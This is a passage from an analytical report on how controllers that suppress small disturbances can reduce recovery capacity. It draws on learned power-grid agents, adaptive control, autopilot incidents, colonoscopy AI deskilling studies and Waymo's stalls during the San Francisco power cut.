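In OPA, preventing small blackouts weakens the grid over years by delaying upgrades. In Spain, damping the oscillations reduced the margin for about ten minutes, and operators could have restored it by connecting the reactors. The Spanish case therefore supports the idea that suppressing one disturbance can make a grid more vulnerable to another, but it isn't evidence that the grid weakens over years as it does in OPA.

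The operators were not minimising interventions either. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and warns that so many can make it harder to keep track of the state of the grid. The equipment that adjusts transformers came closest to minimising interventions. Bialek explains that it ignores small deviations and waits before acting, to avoid unnecessary operations. This threshold rule made the equipment act too late, the opposite of early suppression, and was one of several reasons why the response to the rising voltage was slow.

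In the years before the blackout, wind and solar plants in Spain gradually replaced conventional ones, which had supplied most of the continuous voltage control. On the day of the blackout, only ten conventional plants were providing it, and few of them were in the south, where much of the solar power is. Investment, market prices and outdated rules caused this loss of margin, and there is no sign that a lack of small failures was responsible.

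Letting small failures happen does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. Small failures were common on the Spanish grid before the blackout. EPRI reports that voltages had repeatedly exceeded their limits, and that high voltage had often disconnected generators and customers. In the OPA model, engineers strengthen whatever has just failed, but in Spain these failures did not lead to enough improvement. The operator began to authorise renewable plants to control voltage only after the blackout.

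The panel recommends that operators check the cause of every unexpected generator disconnection, even in normal conditions, and correct any faulty settings they find. Operators could then learn from failures far too small to count as blackouts. This would also weaken the link between blackouts and repairs on which OPA's result depends, because engineers could make repairs before any customers lost power.

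## What do learned grid controllers do when they act only in emergencies?

The OPA model simulates a grid over decades. Researchers have also trained programs to run simulated grids for days or weeks, and nearly all of these programs do nothing until a line is close to its limit. The programs' results show what can happen when a controller handles emergencies well but does no maintenance between them.

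The programs, called agents, use reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many trials, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run, usually with later rewards counting for less.

### The Grid2Op simulator

Most of this work uses Grid2Op, a simulator that the French grid operator RTE built and has used in public competitions. Each step represents five minutes. The agent receives the load on every line as a share of its limit, the output of each generator, the demand at each point, any planned maintenance and the current layout of the grid.

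The layout is also what the agent mainly controls. Each substation has two busbars, which are metal bars that lines, generators and customers connect to. When everything is on one bar, the substation is a single junction. The agent can split it into two junctions by moving some of the connections to the other bar, which changes the routes power takes through the grid. Switching costs almost nothing, whereas paying power plants to change their output is expensive.

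A line that stays overloaded for three steps disconnects and can't be reconnected for at least ten steps. The agent can change only one substation per step. In some versions, a simulated opponent also cuts lines without warning, as a storm might. The run ends as soon as any customer or generator is cut off.

In the competitions, an agent scores −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing no better than an agent that never acts, and 80 for surviving every scenario. It can reach 100 only by also keeping costs low. The score therefore mostly measures how long the grid survives, which is close to ecological resilience when an opponent is cutting lines. It doesn't measure how well anyone could restore the grid after a blackout, because the simulation ends at the blackout.

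### Why the agents wait

A winning team in the first competition in 2019 used an agent that stayed idle until a line's load passed a warning level. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that every later entry it reviews uses such a rule. The thresholds range from 60 to 100 per cent of a line's limit and average about 93 per cent. The rule makes training easier because the agent doesn't have to learn to leave a healthy grid alone.

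In most cases, then, these agents act rarely because their designers imposed a rule, not because the reward penalises interventions. The agent that won the 2023 competition is an exception. According to van der Sar and colleagues, it received 4 extra points for every step in which it did nothing. Reducing a line's load from 120 to 80 per cent of its limit would have raised the rest of the reward by only 1.6 points per step, so an agent that considered only the next step would have left the overload alone. Acting could still increase the total reward over several steps, or by preventing a blackout, which would deduct 10 points and end the run. The bonus in effect penalises every action, and its immediate effect is to encourage waiting rather than early suppression. Van der Sar and colleagues compared several reward functions but not this one, so their results don't show how much the bonus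 changed the agent's behaviour.

The 2021 competition instead used an "attention budget" to limit how often agents could raise an alarm to call a human operator. A failed run scored better if the agent had raised the alarm in good time. An agent could have saved its budget by preventing problems early, but the one that came second still rerouted power only when the grid was in danger.

Penalising overloads directly has not produced careful agents either. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) tested common learning methods on tasks designed with grid operators. On a 14-substation grid, agents with an explicit limit on overloads had worse overloads than agents without one. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the limit made the task too hard to learn.

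### Restoring the layout in calm periods

A change that relieves an overload can leave the grid vulnerable later. Suppose two lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, feed a substation that serves two towns. During the day, the towns use 90 and 75 megawatts. The first line resists current half as much as the second, so it carries two thirds of the total, or 110 megawatts, and is overloaded. If the agent splits the substation so that each line serves one town, the lines carry 90 and 75 megawatts, and neither is overloaded.

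At night, the towns use only 70 and 20 megawatts. If a storm cuts the first line, the first town loses power. The second line could have carried all 90 megawatts if someone had rejoined the two halves of the substation. But an agent that acts only above 90 per cent of a line's limit would not have rejoined them, because no line was near that level.

An agent that acts only in emergencies can't learn to restore the grid's layout by itself, because the threshold rule prevents it from acting in the quiet steps that follow. It may still learn to prefer emergency measures that leave the grid in better shape, because its training can count the rewards from those steps.

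The main experiment on learned grid controllers that act only in emergencies is in *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023). It used about a third of a standard 118-substation test grid and an opponent that cut lines from a set of ten. Because results varied a lot with chance, every agent ran through all 24 scenarios, each lasting about a week, with each of 30 random seeds.

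The basic agent waits until a line reaches 90 per cent of its limit. It then simulates 208 possible changes to the layout and chooses the one with the lowest predicted load on the busiest line in the next step. A second version can also choose from 300 changes that should keep the grid stable if it loses another line. The third version adds a rule for calm periods. When every line is below 80 per cent of its limit, it simulates returning altered substations to their original layout, and changes them back if the prediction is better.

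| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 |
| Acts in emergencies | 38.44 |
| Acts in emergencies, with the 300 extra changes | 41.88 |
| Same, and restores the layout in calm periods | 48.90 |
| Learned agent that also restores the layout | 49.12 |

Restoring the layout raised the mean score by 17 per cent, from 41.88 to 48.90 (p = 6.9 × 10⁻⁸), about twice the gain from the 300 extra changes. But both agents in this comparison follow fixed rules. The learned agent did no better than the best rule-based one (p = 0.85), and Lehna and colleagues did not compare it with a version that did not restore the layout.

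The result supports the fairly narrow claim that a controller can reduce the grid's later chance of survival by leaving out maintenance. It isn't evidence about early suppression, because neither agent acts when loads are below 90 per cent of the lines' limits, except for the restoring that one of them does. A week is also too short for demand to grow or for engineers to strengthen the lines, both of which happen in OPA.

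It is less clear why restoring the layout helped. The only record Lehna and colleagues show doesn't support the expected explanation, that agents without the rule drift further and further from the original layout. It covers one week in July, which all the agents survived. Every agent's layout came to differ from the original at up to three substations and then returned to it. Later that week, the rule-based agents again changed three substations, while the learned agent changed two. A week in which some agents failed would have been more informative.

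The same record shows a drawback of the rule. After 13 July, the restoring agent kept switching the layout back and forth, possibly because the load on the busiest line was hovering around 90 per cent. Such switching would be undesirable in a real substation. To limit it, the agent that won the 2022 competition waits a minimum time between restorations, and a 2025 agent restores the layout only between 3 and 6 a.m., when the grid tends to be more stable.

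The rule also scores a layout by its predicted load, not by what would happen if a line failed. In the two-town example, restoring the layout at night lowers the load on the busiest line from 70 to 60 megawatts, so the agent would restore it. But if the towns used 50 and 40 megawatts, restoring would raise that load from 50 to 60. The agent would probably keep the substation split, even though a storm could still cut off the first town. A better rule would compare how the two layouts perform after the loss of each line.

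### Does restoring help on other grids?

Marchesini and colleagues ran a broader test with learned agents. They combined three learning methods (DQN, PPO and SAC) with two rules for periods when every line is below 95 per cent of its limit. One rule keeps the agent idle, and the other has it restore the original layout one substation at a time. The figures below are the average share of a month that the grid survived.

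| Grid | Opponent cuts lines | DQN: idle → restoring | PPO: idle → restoring | SAC: idle → restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | 0.86 → 0.74 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.56 → 0.16 |
| 118 substations | No | 0.17 → 0.18 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| 36 substations | Yes | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.29 | 0.10 → 0.13 |
| 118 substations, with batteries | Yes | 0.19 → 0.27 | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.15 → 0.19 |

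With every learning method, restoring the layout did worse than idling on the smallest grid and better on the three larger ones. The improvement was greater on the two grids where an opponent cuts lines than on the large grid without an opponent, again with every method. We would expect this if the original layout mainly helps the grid survive sudden losses, as in the two-town example. The evidence is only suggestive, because the grids differ in other ways and each figure is an average of five runs. The comparison may also understate the benefit of restoring the layout, because the restoring agents ran more slowly and so got less training within the same time limit.

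On the larger grids, even the best agents survived less than a third of the month on average, so the rule delays failure there but does not come close to preventing it.

The size of the grid doesn't fully explain the poor result on 14 substations. Van der Sar and colleagues also tested a grid of that size, without an opponent, and found that restoring the layout could raise the share of completed episodes from 78.6 to 88.8 per cent. The benefit depended on how the agents had trained. Adding the restoring rule to agents trained without it made no difference, and agents trained with a strict version, which restored the layout only when every line was below 80 per cent, did no better than agents without any rule.

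The successful agents needed very few actions to get the benefit. They restored a substation about three or four times per episode, over some 24 days of simulated operation. The grid's greatest distance from its original layout was about five substations with or without the rule. So if the rule helps by keeping the grid close to that layout, it must do so by shortening the time spent away from it, not by preventing the largest departures.

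Agents that trained with the rule also came to depend on it. One group of these agents completed 87.8 per cent of episodes with the rule in place, but 34.0 per cent after van der Sar and colleagues removed it. Agents that had never had the rule completed 78.6 per cent. The first group had presumably learned emergency measures that worked well only if something else reversed them later. So when one part of a control system does maintenance, the whole system can perform better while another part becomes less able to cope alone.

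### What happens when agents act earlier?

In a separate test on the 14-substation grid, Van der Sar and colleagues varied how early the agent responds to a rising load, which the comparisons above hold fixed. They trained agents to act at one threshold and then ran them at several. The table gives the share of episodes the agents completed with no opponent.

| Agent acts when a line reaches | Trained to act at 80% | Trained to act at 95% | Trained to act at 99% |
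|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of its limit | 13.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 56.8% | 42.4% | 32.0% |
| 95% | 64.6% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| 99% | 60.6% | 91.6% | 92.6% |

Agents performed very poorly when they acted early. Even agents that had trained to act at 80 per cent completed more than four times as many episodes when they had to wait until 90 per cent, so unfamiliar situations alone do not explain the failures in the top row. Van der Sar and colleagues expect waiting to stop helping above 100 per cent, where lines might disconnect before the agent acts.

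Marchesini and colleagues also found that agents that had to stay idle below 95 per cent survived longer than agents that could act at any time, on all four grids and with all three learning methods.

The harm in these simulations comes from the interventions themselves. The simulations contain nothing like fuel that builds up when small disturbances are suppressed, so the result isn't strong evidence that early suppression weakens a system. A line at 80 per cent of its limit is usually in no danger, and its load may fall again within hours as demand changes. An agent that responds anyway gains little and risks moving the grid into a worse layout. In the earlier cost example, a disturbance with only a small chance of escalating wasn't worth suppressing, and here suppression can also cause an escalation.

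*HUGO* (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of action matters at least as much as its timing. The researchers ran each agent on the full grid of 118 substations, with an opponent, through 52 week-long scenarios with 20 random seeds. All three of their agents restored the original layout in calm periods.

- An agent that acted at 95 per cent of a line's limit scored 37.13 and survived for a median of 3.4 days.
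- A similar agent, retrained to act at 85 per cent, scored 33.07 and survived for 2.8 days. The gap in score is about three standard errors.
- A third agent acted like the first above 95 per cent. Between 85 and 95 per cent, it tried to move the grid into one of 500 chosen layouts. It scored 41.26 and survived for 4.3 days.

Early action reduced the grid's chance of survival when the agent chose single changes to deal with the current load, but increased it when the agent aimed for a layout that had worked well before. The difference between the first and third agents was significant (p = 0.0017).

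Lehna and colleagues found the 500 layouts by letting a rule-based agent run the grid and counting how many steps it spent idle in each layout. They chose the layouts with the highest counts as targets. These states, in which the controller rarely needed to intervene, turned out to be robust. The majority of the 50 layouts the agent used most often differed from the original at only one or two substations. Minimising interventions and preserving resilience can therefore favour the same states, at least over a week and on a grid that doesn't otherwise change.

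### How far the simulations are from real grids

According to Marchesini and colleagues, real operators prefer to keep the grid's starting layout when conditions are normal. Replacing them with a learned controller that acted only in emergencies would therefore remove an existing form of maintenance. However, experts disagree about how often switches can operate safely without wearing out, and a simulator that puts no penalty on switching can't show whether the benefits of frequently restoring the layout would outweigh the wear.

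Grid2Op also leaves out some of the ways real grids fail. In the competition versions, the simulator handles voltage control and the balance between generation and demand, so the agent only has to keep lines from overloading. An agent could therefore score well without ever facing a disturbance like the excessive voltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025.

The tests with an opponent come closest to measuring survival after a large shock, and the agents do badly in them. On the 14-substation grid of van der Sar and colleagues, no agent completed an episode once an opponent was cutting lines. The best agent in the threshold tests survived about 7 per cent of the steps. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest that this opponent may be too severe, since cutting certain lines can make the grid almost impossible to run. When every agent fails this quickly, we can learn little from the test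 about which behaviours preserve resilience over time.

Some of the work is moving towards practical use. Lehna and colleagues point to GridOptions, a tool that looks a day ahead for layouts that would prevent congestion on real grids. This lets operators choose a layout before an emergency, but relieving expected congestion doesn't show how the grid would recover from an unexpected shock. Marchesini and colleagues say their benchmark is only a first step and deployment will need more realistic simulators.

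The newest methods mostly try to make better decisions faster. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) trains a network to predict the risk of overload after each possible action, so the agent has to consider only a few of them. The method still concentrates its computation on safety-critical states. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) is inspired by AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looks several moves ahead. An agent that looks ahead could in principle discover the value of restoring a layout without being given a separate rule, but only if its search reaches the next emergency. The AlphaZero-style agent that won the 2022 competition still used a restoring rule that its designers had added.

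## What do controllers and operators stop learning when little goes wrong?

A simulator can give a grid controller as many emergencies as its training needs, but a controller that learns while running a real system has only that system's data, and so do the people who supervise it. If the controller corrects every disturbance early and in the same way, the data vary very little, and the controller's predictions can be accurate for years even though its model of the system is badly wrong.

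### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose the displacement x of a system follows

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

where u is the controller's action. The number a is the factor by which a displacement changes in one step if nobody intervenes, and b is the strength of the action. The true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, so an uncontrolled displacement grows by 20 per cent per step. The controller uses u = −x, which leaves 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 of each displacement after one step.

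Suppose the controller's model has a = 0.25 and b = 0.05, so that disturbances die away by themselves and the controller's actions have little effect. Because 0.25 − 0.05 is also 0.2, both models make the same predictions, and more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. The same is true of every pair with a − b = 0.2.

The difference matters once the controller uses its model to choose a better value for the gain k in u = −kx. The ideal gain is a/b, because it removes a displacement in a single step. This is 1.2 for the true pair but 5 for the false pair. In the real system, a gain of 5 multiplies the displacement by 1.2 − 5 = −3.8 at each step, so a displacement of 0.01 changes sign every step and exceeds 2 in size after four steps.

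Most wrong models do less harm. For any positive b on the line a − b = 0.2, the chosen gain is 1 + 0.2/b, which makes the real system unstable only if the estimate of b is below one sixth. An estimate of (0.7, 0.5), with b at half its true value, gives a gain of 1.4 and a real factor of −0.2, so displacements shrink as fast as they did before. This fits a general result in adaptive control, the study of controllers that estimate a system while running it. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) points out that a controller can hold a system to its target without learning the true parameters.

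To learn them, it needs data that vary enough, a condition that engineers call persistent excitation. Let φ(t) be the pair (x(t), u(t)), written as a column. The data are persistently exciting if there is some window length T and some α > 0 such that, in every window of T steps,

Σ φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ ≥ αI

where I is the identity matrix. This means that the data must vary by some minimum amount in every direction of the plane of x and u. With u = −x, the sum x + u is always zero, so the data lie on a single line and the condition fails. Larger disturbances would not help, since the controller would respond to them in the same proportion.

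With a threshold rule, both a and b can be estimated, because data from when the controller is idle give a, and data from when it acts with u = −x give a − b. A controller penalised for every action may therefore learn more about its system than one that corrects every small displacement, although it will learn about b slowly if it seldom acts.

### Quiet running and sudden bursts

A controller that starts with a good estimate can still end up with a wrong one. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) shows that several widely used estimation methods can lead to bursts, in which a system that has been running quietly suddenly fluctuates widely and then settles again.

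Annaswamy and Fradkov explain the cycle with the same kind of equation as above. Small disturbances make the estimates drift, and without enough excitation the data don't correct them. Eventually the gain brings the real factor to about −1, and the system starts to oscillate. The oscillation then supplies the missing information. In the example, the data under a gain of 5 show that a − 5b = −3.8. The only solution that also satisfies a − b = 0.2 is a = 1.2 and b = 1. The controller corrects its model, the system settles, and the drift can begin again.

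Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, argues that the problem comes from what such methods try to minimise rather than from the details of any one method. He proves that, for a wide class of them, arbitrarily small disturbances can produce large bursts. The size of the worst burst depends on the range of parameter values the designer allows and the strength of the signals, but hardly on the size of the disturbance. The proof constructs the most damaging disturbance possible, so it doesn't show how often bursts would happen in practice.

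His analysis of systems that change slowly is more relevant to forests and grids. During a quiet period, some changes in the system don't affect the prediction error, so the estimator cannot detect them. The error jumps as soon as the inputs change in a way that exposes the difference. A slow variable could behave like this, changing how the system would respond to a large disturbance but not to small ones.

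One remedy is a dead zone, in which the controller ignores prediction errors below a set size. According to Tsakalis, this is a partial remedy if the system is fixed, but gives no comparable guarantee if the system changes slowly. A reviewer of the 1985 paper remarked that the algorithms in one earlier textbook avoid bursting. Twelve years later, Tsakalis still considered bursting a major obstacle to reliable adaptive control. A newer method, in *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024), removes estimation errors in the directions where the data can reveal them and leaves the estimate unchanged in the others. This prevents drift, but any initial error in those other directions remains.

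### The price of finding out

In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum argued that the best controller for an uncertain system should probe the system to learn about it and act cautiously while the controller is uncertain. He called this idea dual control.

Caution alone would prevent the burst in the example. Suppose the controller treats the true and false pairs as equally likely and chooses the gain that minimises the expected squared displacement one step later. That gain is 1.21, which gives a factor of −0.01 if the first pair is right and 0.19 if the second is. The controller works well in either case because it no longer relies on one model being right.

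To learn which model is right, the controller can add a small random amount v to each action. The system then follows x(t+1) = 0.2·x(t) + b·v(t) + noise, and the effect of v reveals b. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the controller needs to know b to within a standard error of 0.1, it could probe in either of these ways:

| Standard deviation of the probe | Steps needed | Increase in the variance of x | Total extra squared displacement |
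|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1% | 104 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 25% | 104 |

Probing gently spreads the squared displacement out but leaves the total the same, equal to that from 100 steps of ordinary running. The benefit comes only when the controller changes its gain or the system changes, so a controller with a short horizon has the same reason to avoid probing as it has to suppress disturbances whose later harm it ignores.

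A controller need not probe at full strength forever. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) proposes a probe that shrinks as the controller's estimates improve. The probe must not shrink faster than the estimates improve, because estimates that are still wrong when it disappears cannot converge afterwards. The controller also learns more slowly with a shrinking probe than with a constant one. The convergence guarantee applies to parameters that stay fixed. If fuel or load keeps changing them, the controller will have to maintain some probing or restart it from time to time.

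### Critical slowing down

A manager who has no accurate model may still get some warning of a regime shift, because a system often recovers more slowly from small disturbances as its basin of attraction shrinks. This is called critical slowing down. When it happens, new disturbances arrive before the system has recovered from earlier ones, so its fluctuations grow and each measurement becomes more like the last.

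Let φ now be the share of a displacement that remains after one step without control, and suppose an independent push with variance 1 arrives at each step. Without control, the variance of the displacement is 1/(1 − φ²), and the correlation between one measurement and the next is φ. The table shows what happens as φ rises from 0.5, far from the threshold, to 0.95, close to it. One controller always removes an amount equal to half the current displacement. The other adjusts its gain so that 0.2 of each displacement always remains after one step.

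| | Variance | Correlation | Typical size of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 1.3 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 0.95 | – |
| Fixed gain | 1.0 → 1.25 | 0 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.56 |
| Adjusted gain | 1.04 → 1.04 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.31 → 0.77 |

With a fixed gain, the rise in variance almost disappears, but the correlation increases as much as it would without control. With an adjusted gain, neither the variance nor the correlation changes, so someone who monitored only the state of the system would have no warning. The warning is in the controller's actions, which have to be 2.5 times as large to keep the system equally steady. An owner who counts only escalations and treats small corrections as negligible may not record these actions.

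A controller can also make poor use of a visible warning. García Cantú Ros, Fluschnik and Kropp (2014), in *Variance-based control of regime shifts*, simulated a system with two stable states and a controller that increases exploitation until the variance passes a limit, then eases off. The result depended on how much of the past the controller used to calculate the variance. With a window of 10 time units, the system shifted to the other state. The shift raised the variance and the controller eased off, but the variance fell again once the system had settled in its new state, and exploitation resumed without limit. Low variance can therefore mean that a shift has already happened. With a window of 11, the system went back and forth between the two states, and with 35 it stayed in the original one. These runs had no random noise, so a real controller would need a longer record to separate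 a warning from chance.

### Silent compensation and the ironies of automation

Much the same problem arises when people supervise an automatic controller. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task partly because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operators have to monitor the process and take over when something goes wrong. But little happens in the process, and people monitor such processes badly after about half an hour.

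Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date picture of the process. Routine automation removes both, because operators maintain them by controlling the process by hand. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects until the fault is too large to correct. She saw an irony in the fact that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator, may need the most spending on operator training.

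China Airlines Flight 006 is a well-known example of a concealed fault. On 19 February 1985, one of the Boeing 747's right-hand engines lost power at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, and the uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it held the wings level with the ailerons and spoilers, the control surfaces on the wings. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot used more and more of their range. The crew were concentrating on the engine and the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet in about two and a half minutes before he regained control. Two people were seriously injured.

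American investigators blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Tiredness probably mattered too. The crew still knew how to fly, since the captain levelled the aircraft by hand once it came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. But they did not realise how much the autopilot was correcting. The control wheel turned as the autopilot moved the ailerons, but nothing drew their attention to it.

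In 1997, the autopilot of Comair Flight 3272 corrected for the effects of ice on the wings until it disconnected. The aircraft rolled and crashed in Michigan, killing all 29 people on board. Pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the controls.

Neither case shows that years of smooth running had weakened anything. The autopilot used up its reserve of control within minutes, as the operators in Spain did with their reactors. To find out whether skills fade over years, researchers have to test people without their automation.

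### Do pilots forget how to fly?

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They graded the pilots' performance and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew.

The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

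This suggests that the skills most at risk are those needed to work out what is happening, which the crew of Flight 006 had trouble doing. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one stage of their career, so they could not tell whether a pilot had lost a skill or had never been good at it. Easily distracted pilots might also do worse on these tasks for reasons unrelated to automation.

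### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

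The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, they still did about 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, because the system was switched on and off according to the date. Such experienced doctors seem unlikely to have lost a skill through lack of practice in three months when they were using it in nearly half their cases. If the AI did cause the fall, a change in habits seems more likely. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions a study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they had AI assistance. The 19 doctors might have developed the same habit and kept it on days without the AI.

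The fall may also have had other causes. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the AI was introduced. Zhou notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent examining the colon, which strongly affects what they find, and that it is unclear whether the later patients were assigned to AI at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling, and lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends among the possible explanations for this study's result.

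Doctors found the more serious growths about as often after as before, with 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and cancers in six patients before and eight after. There were too few cases to rule out a modest loss, but the significant fall was in how often doctors found any adenoma.

The closest study to a replication found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

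| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds after AI relative to before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The Norwegian study had a better design, since Pedersen and colleagues planned it in advance and removed the AI completely before the last phase. But the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The gap between the Polish odds ratio of 0.69 and the Norwegian 0.93 for experienced doctors could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may mainly have been missing small growths. Finally, the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may not have relied on it.

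After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced doctors did better with AI and lost most of the improvement afterwards. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes that result less certain. Training with AI might even help beginners perform better later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results in later colonoscopies after such training, though they studied only six doctors.

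Even if the Polish fall is real, AI could still help doctors find more adenomas overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI lowers doctors' detection rate by 6 points when they work without it, a hospital still gains overall by using AI in more than about 43 per cent of colonoscopies. However, the doctors in those trials may already have been doing worse than usual without AI. The true gain could then be as small as 2.1 points, and the hospital would have to use AI in about 74 per cent of colonoscopies to break even.

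A hospital that uses AI in every case would gain under either assumption, but it would depend completely on the AI, and its doctors would find fewer adenomas if the AI failed. The AI in these studies does not minimise interventions, so the studies are evidence only about how assistance affects people's performance.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions or in traffic. The cars normally drive themselves but can send a request for help to a remote human operator, which this report calls an escalation.

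Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages.

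City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, according to the county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. That figure may include some cars more than once, since Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

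All this could have happened without any loss of skill or capacity if the support team was always too small for such an event. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours, and the team can answer 300 requests an hour. On an ordinary day it receives about 100 an hour and seems to have plenty of staff. If a power cut raises this to 1,000 an hour, whether on the team's first day or after years of quiet, the backlog grows by 700 an hour, and after the first hour a new request has to wait 2 hours and 20 minutes.

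The company's records from quiet years would still contain almost no information about what happens when one event makes every car ask for help at the same time, just as the data from the steady controller contained none about b. If cars ask independently of one another, an hour with more than 150 requests should come about once a century, so those records would make a capacity of 300 look more than sufficient.

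The Waymo case would show eroded capacity only if the number of cars per operator had risen because requests were rare. That ratio would then be a slow variable, like load on a grid. Waymo says it is now adapting the checks to its "current scale", which suggests the fleet had outgrown them. The checks worked in smaller outages, but that isn't evidence of a decline, because a smaller outage affects fewer cars. Staffing records could settle the question, but at the hearing Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of operators to cars.

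Team size may not have been the only problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and adding operators doesn't help a car that can't reach them. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the support system handles each car separately.

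Officials also complained that Waymo was slow to answer emergency services, taking almost an hour in one case. The company has since given its hotline staff more training. The delays could have occurred because the staff were out of practice at handling emergencies, because they had never been trained for one this large, or because too many people called.

Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This should reduce requests to operators in the next outage. It will also make requests rarer on ordinary days, when the company decides how many operators to employ. If Waymo keeps the team at its present size, more operators will be available for each request in an emergency. If it cuts the team to match the lower demand, an event the update doesn't cover, such as an earthquake, could produce the same backlog with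 fewer people to clear it.

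## How can a controller be designed and tested so that recovery capacity is kept?

Waymo pays for spare operators every day but needs them only in an event like the San Francisco power cut. Any controller rewarded for quiet days has a similar incentive to neglect fuel, spare capacity or practice. Its designers can change what it models, what it is penalised for and which states it may enter, but each change has a drawback.

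### Releasing load on purpose

The most direct remedy for a build-up is to release it before something else does. Suppose load grows by 1 a year. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of an uncontrolled event that releases all of it and does damage equal to the load squared. If N is the number of years from one event to the next, the long-run average damage per year is

E[N²] / E[N] = 4,950 / 50 = 99

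If a manager also releases the load whenever it reaches 10, the smaller of N and 10 replaces N in the formula, and the average falls to 88.4/9.15, or about 9.7. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that a planned release does as much damage as an uncontrolled event at the same load, whereas managers can choose to do prescribed burning in suitable weather.

The benefit comes entirely from damage rising with the square of the load. If damage were proportional to load, both policies would average 1 unit of damage a year, because each unit of load would do the same damage whenever it left.

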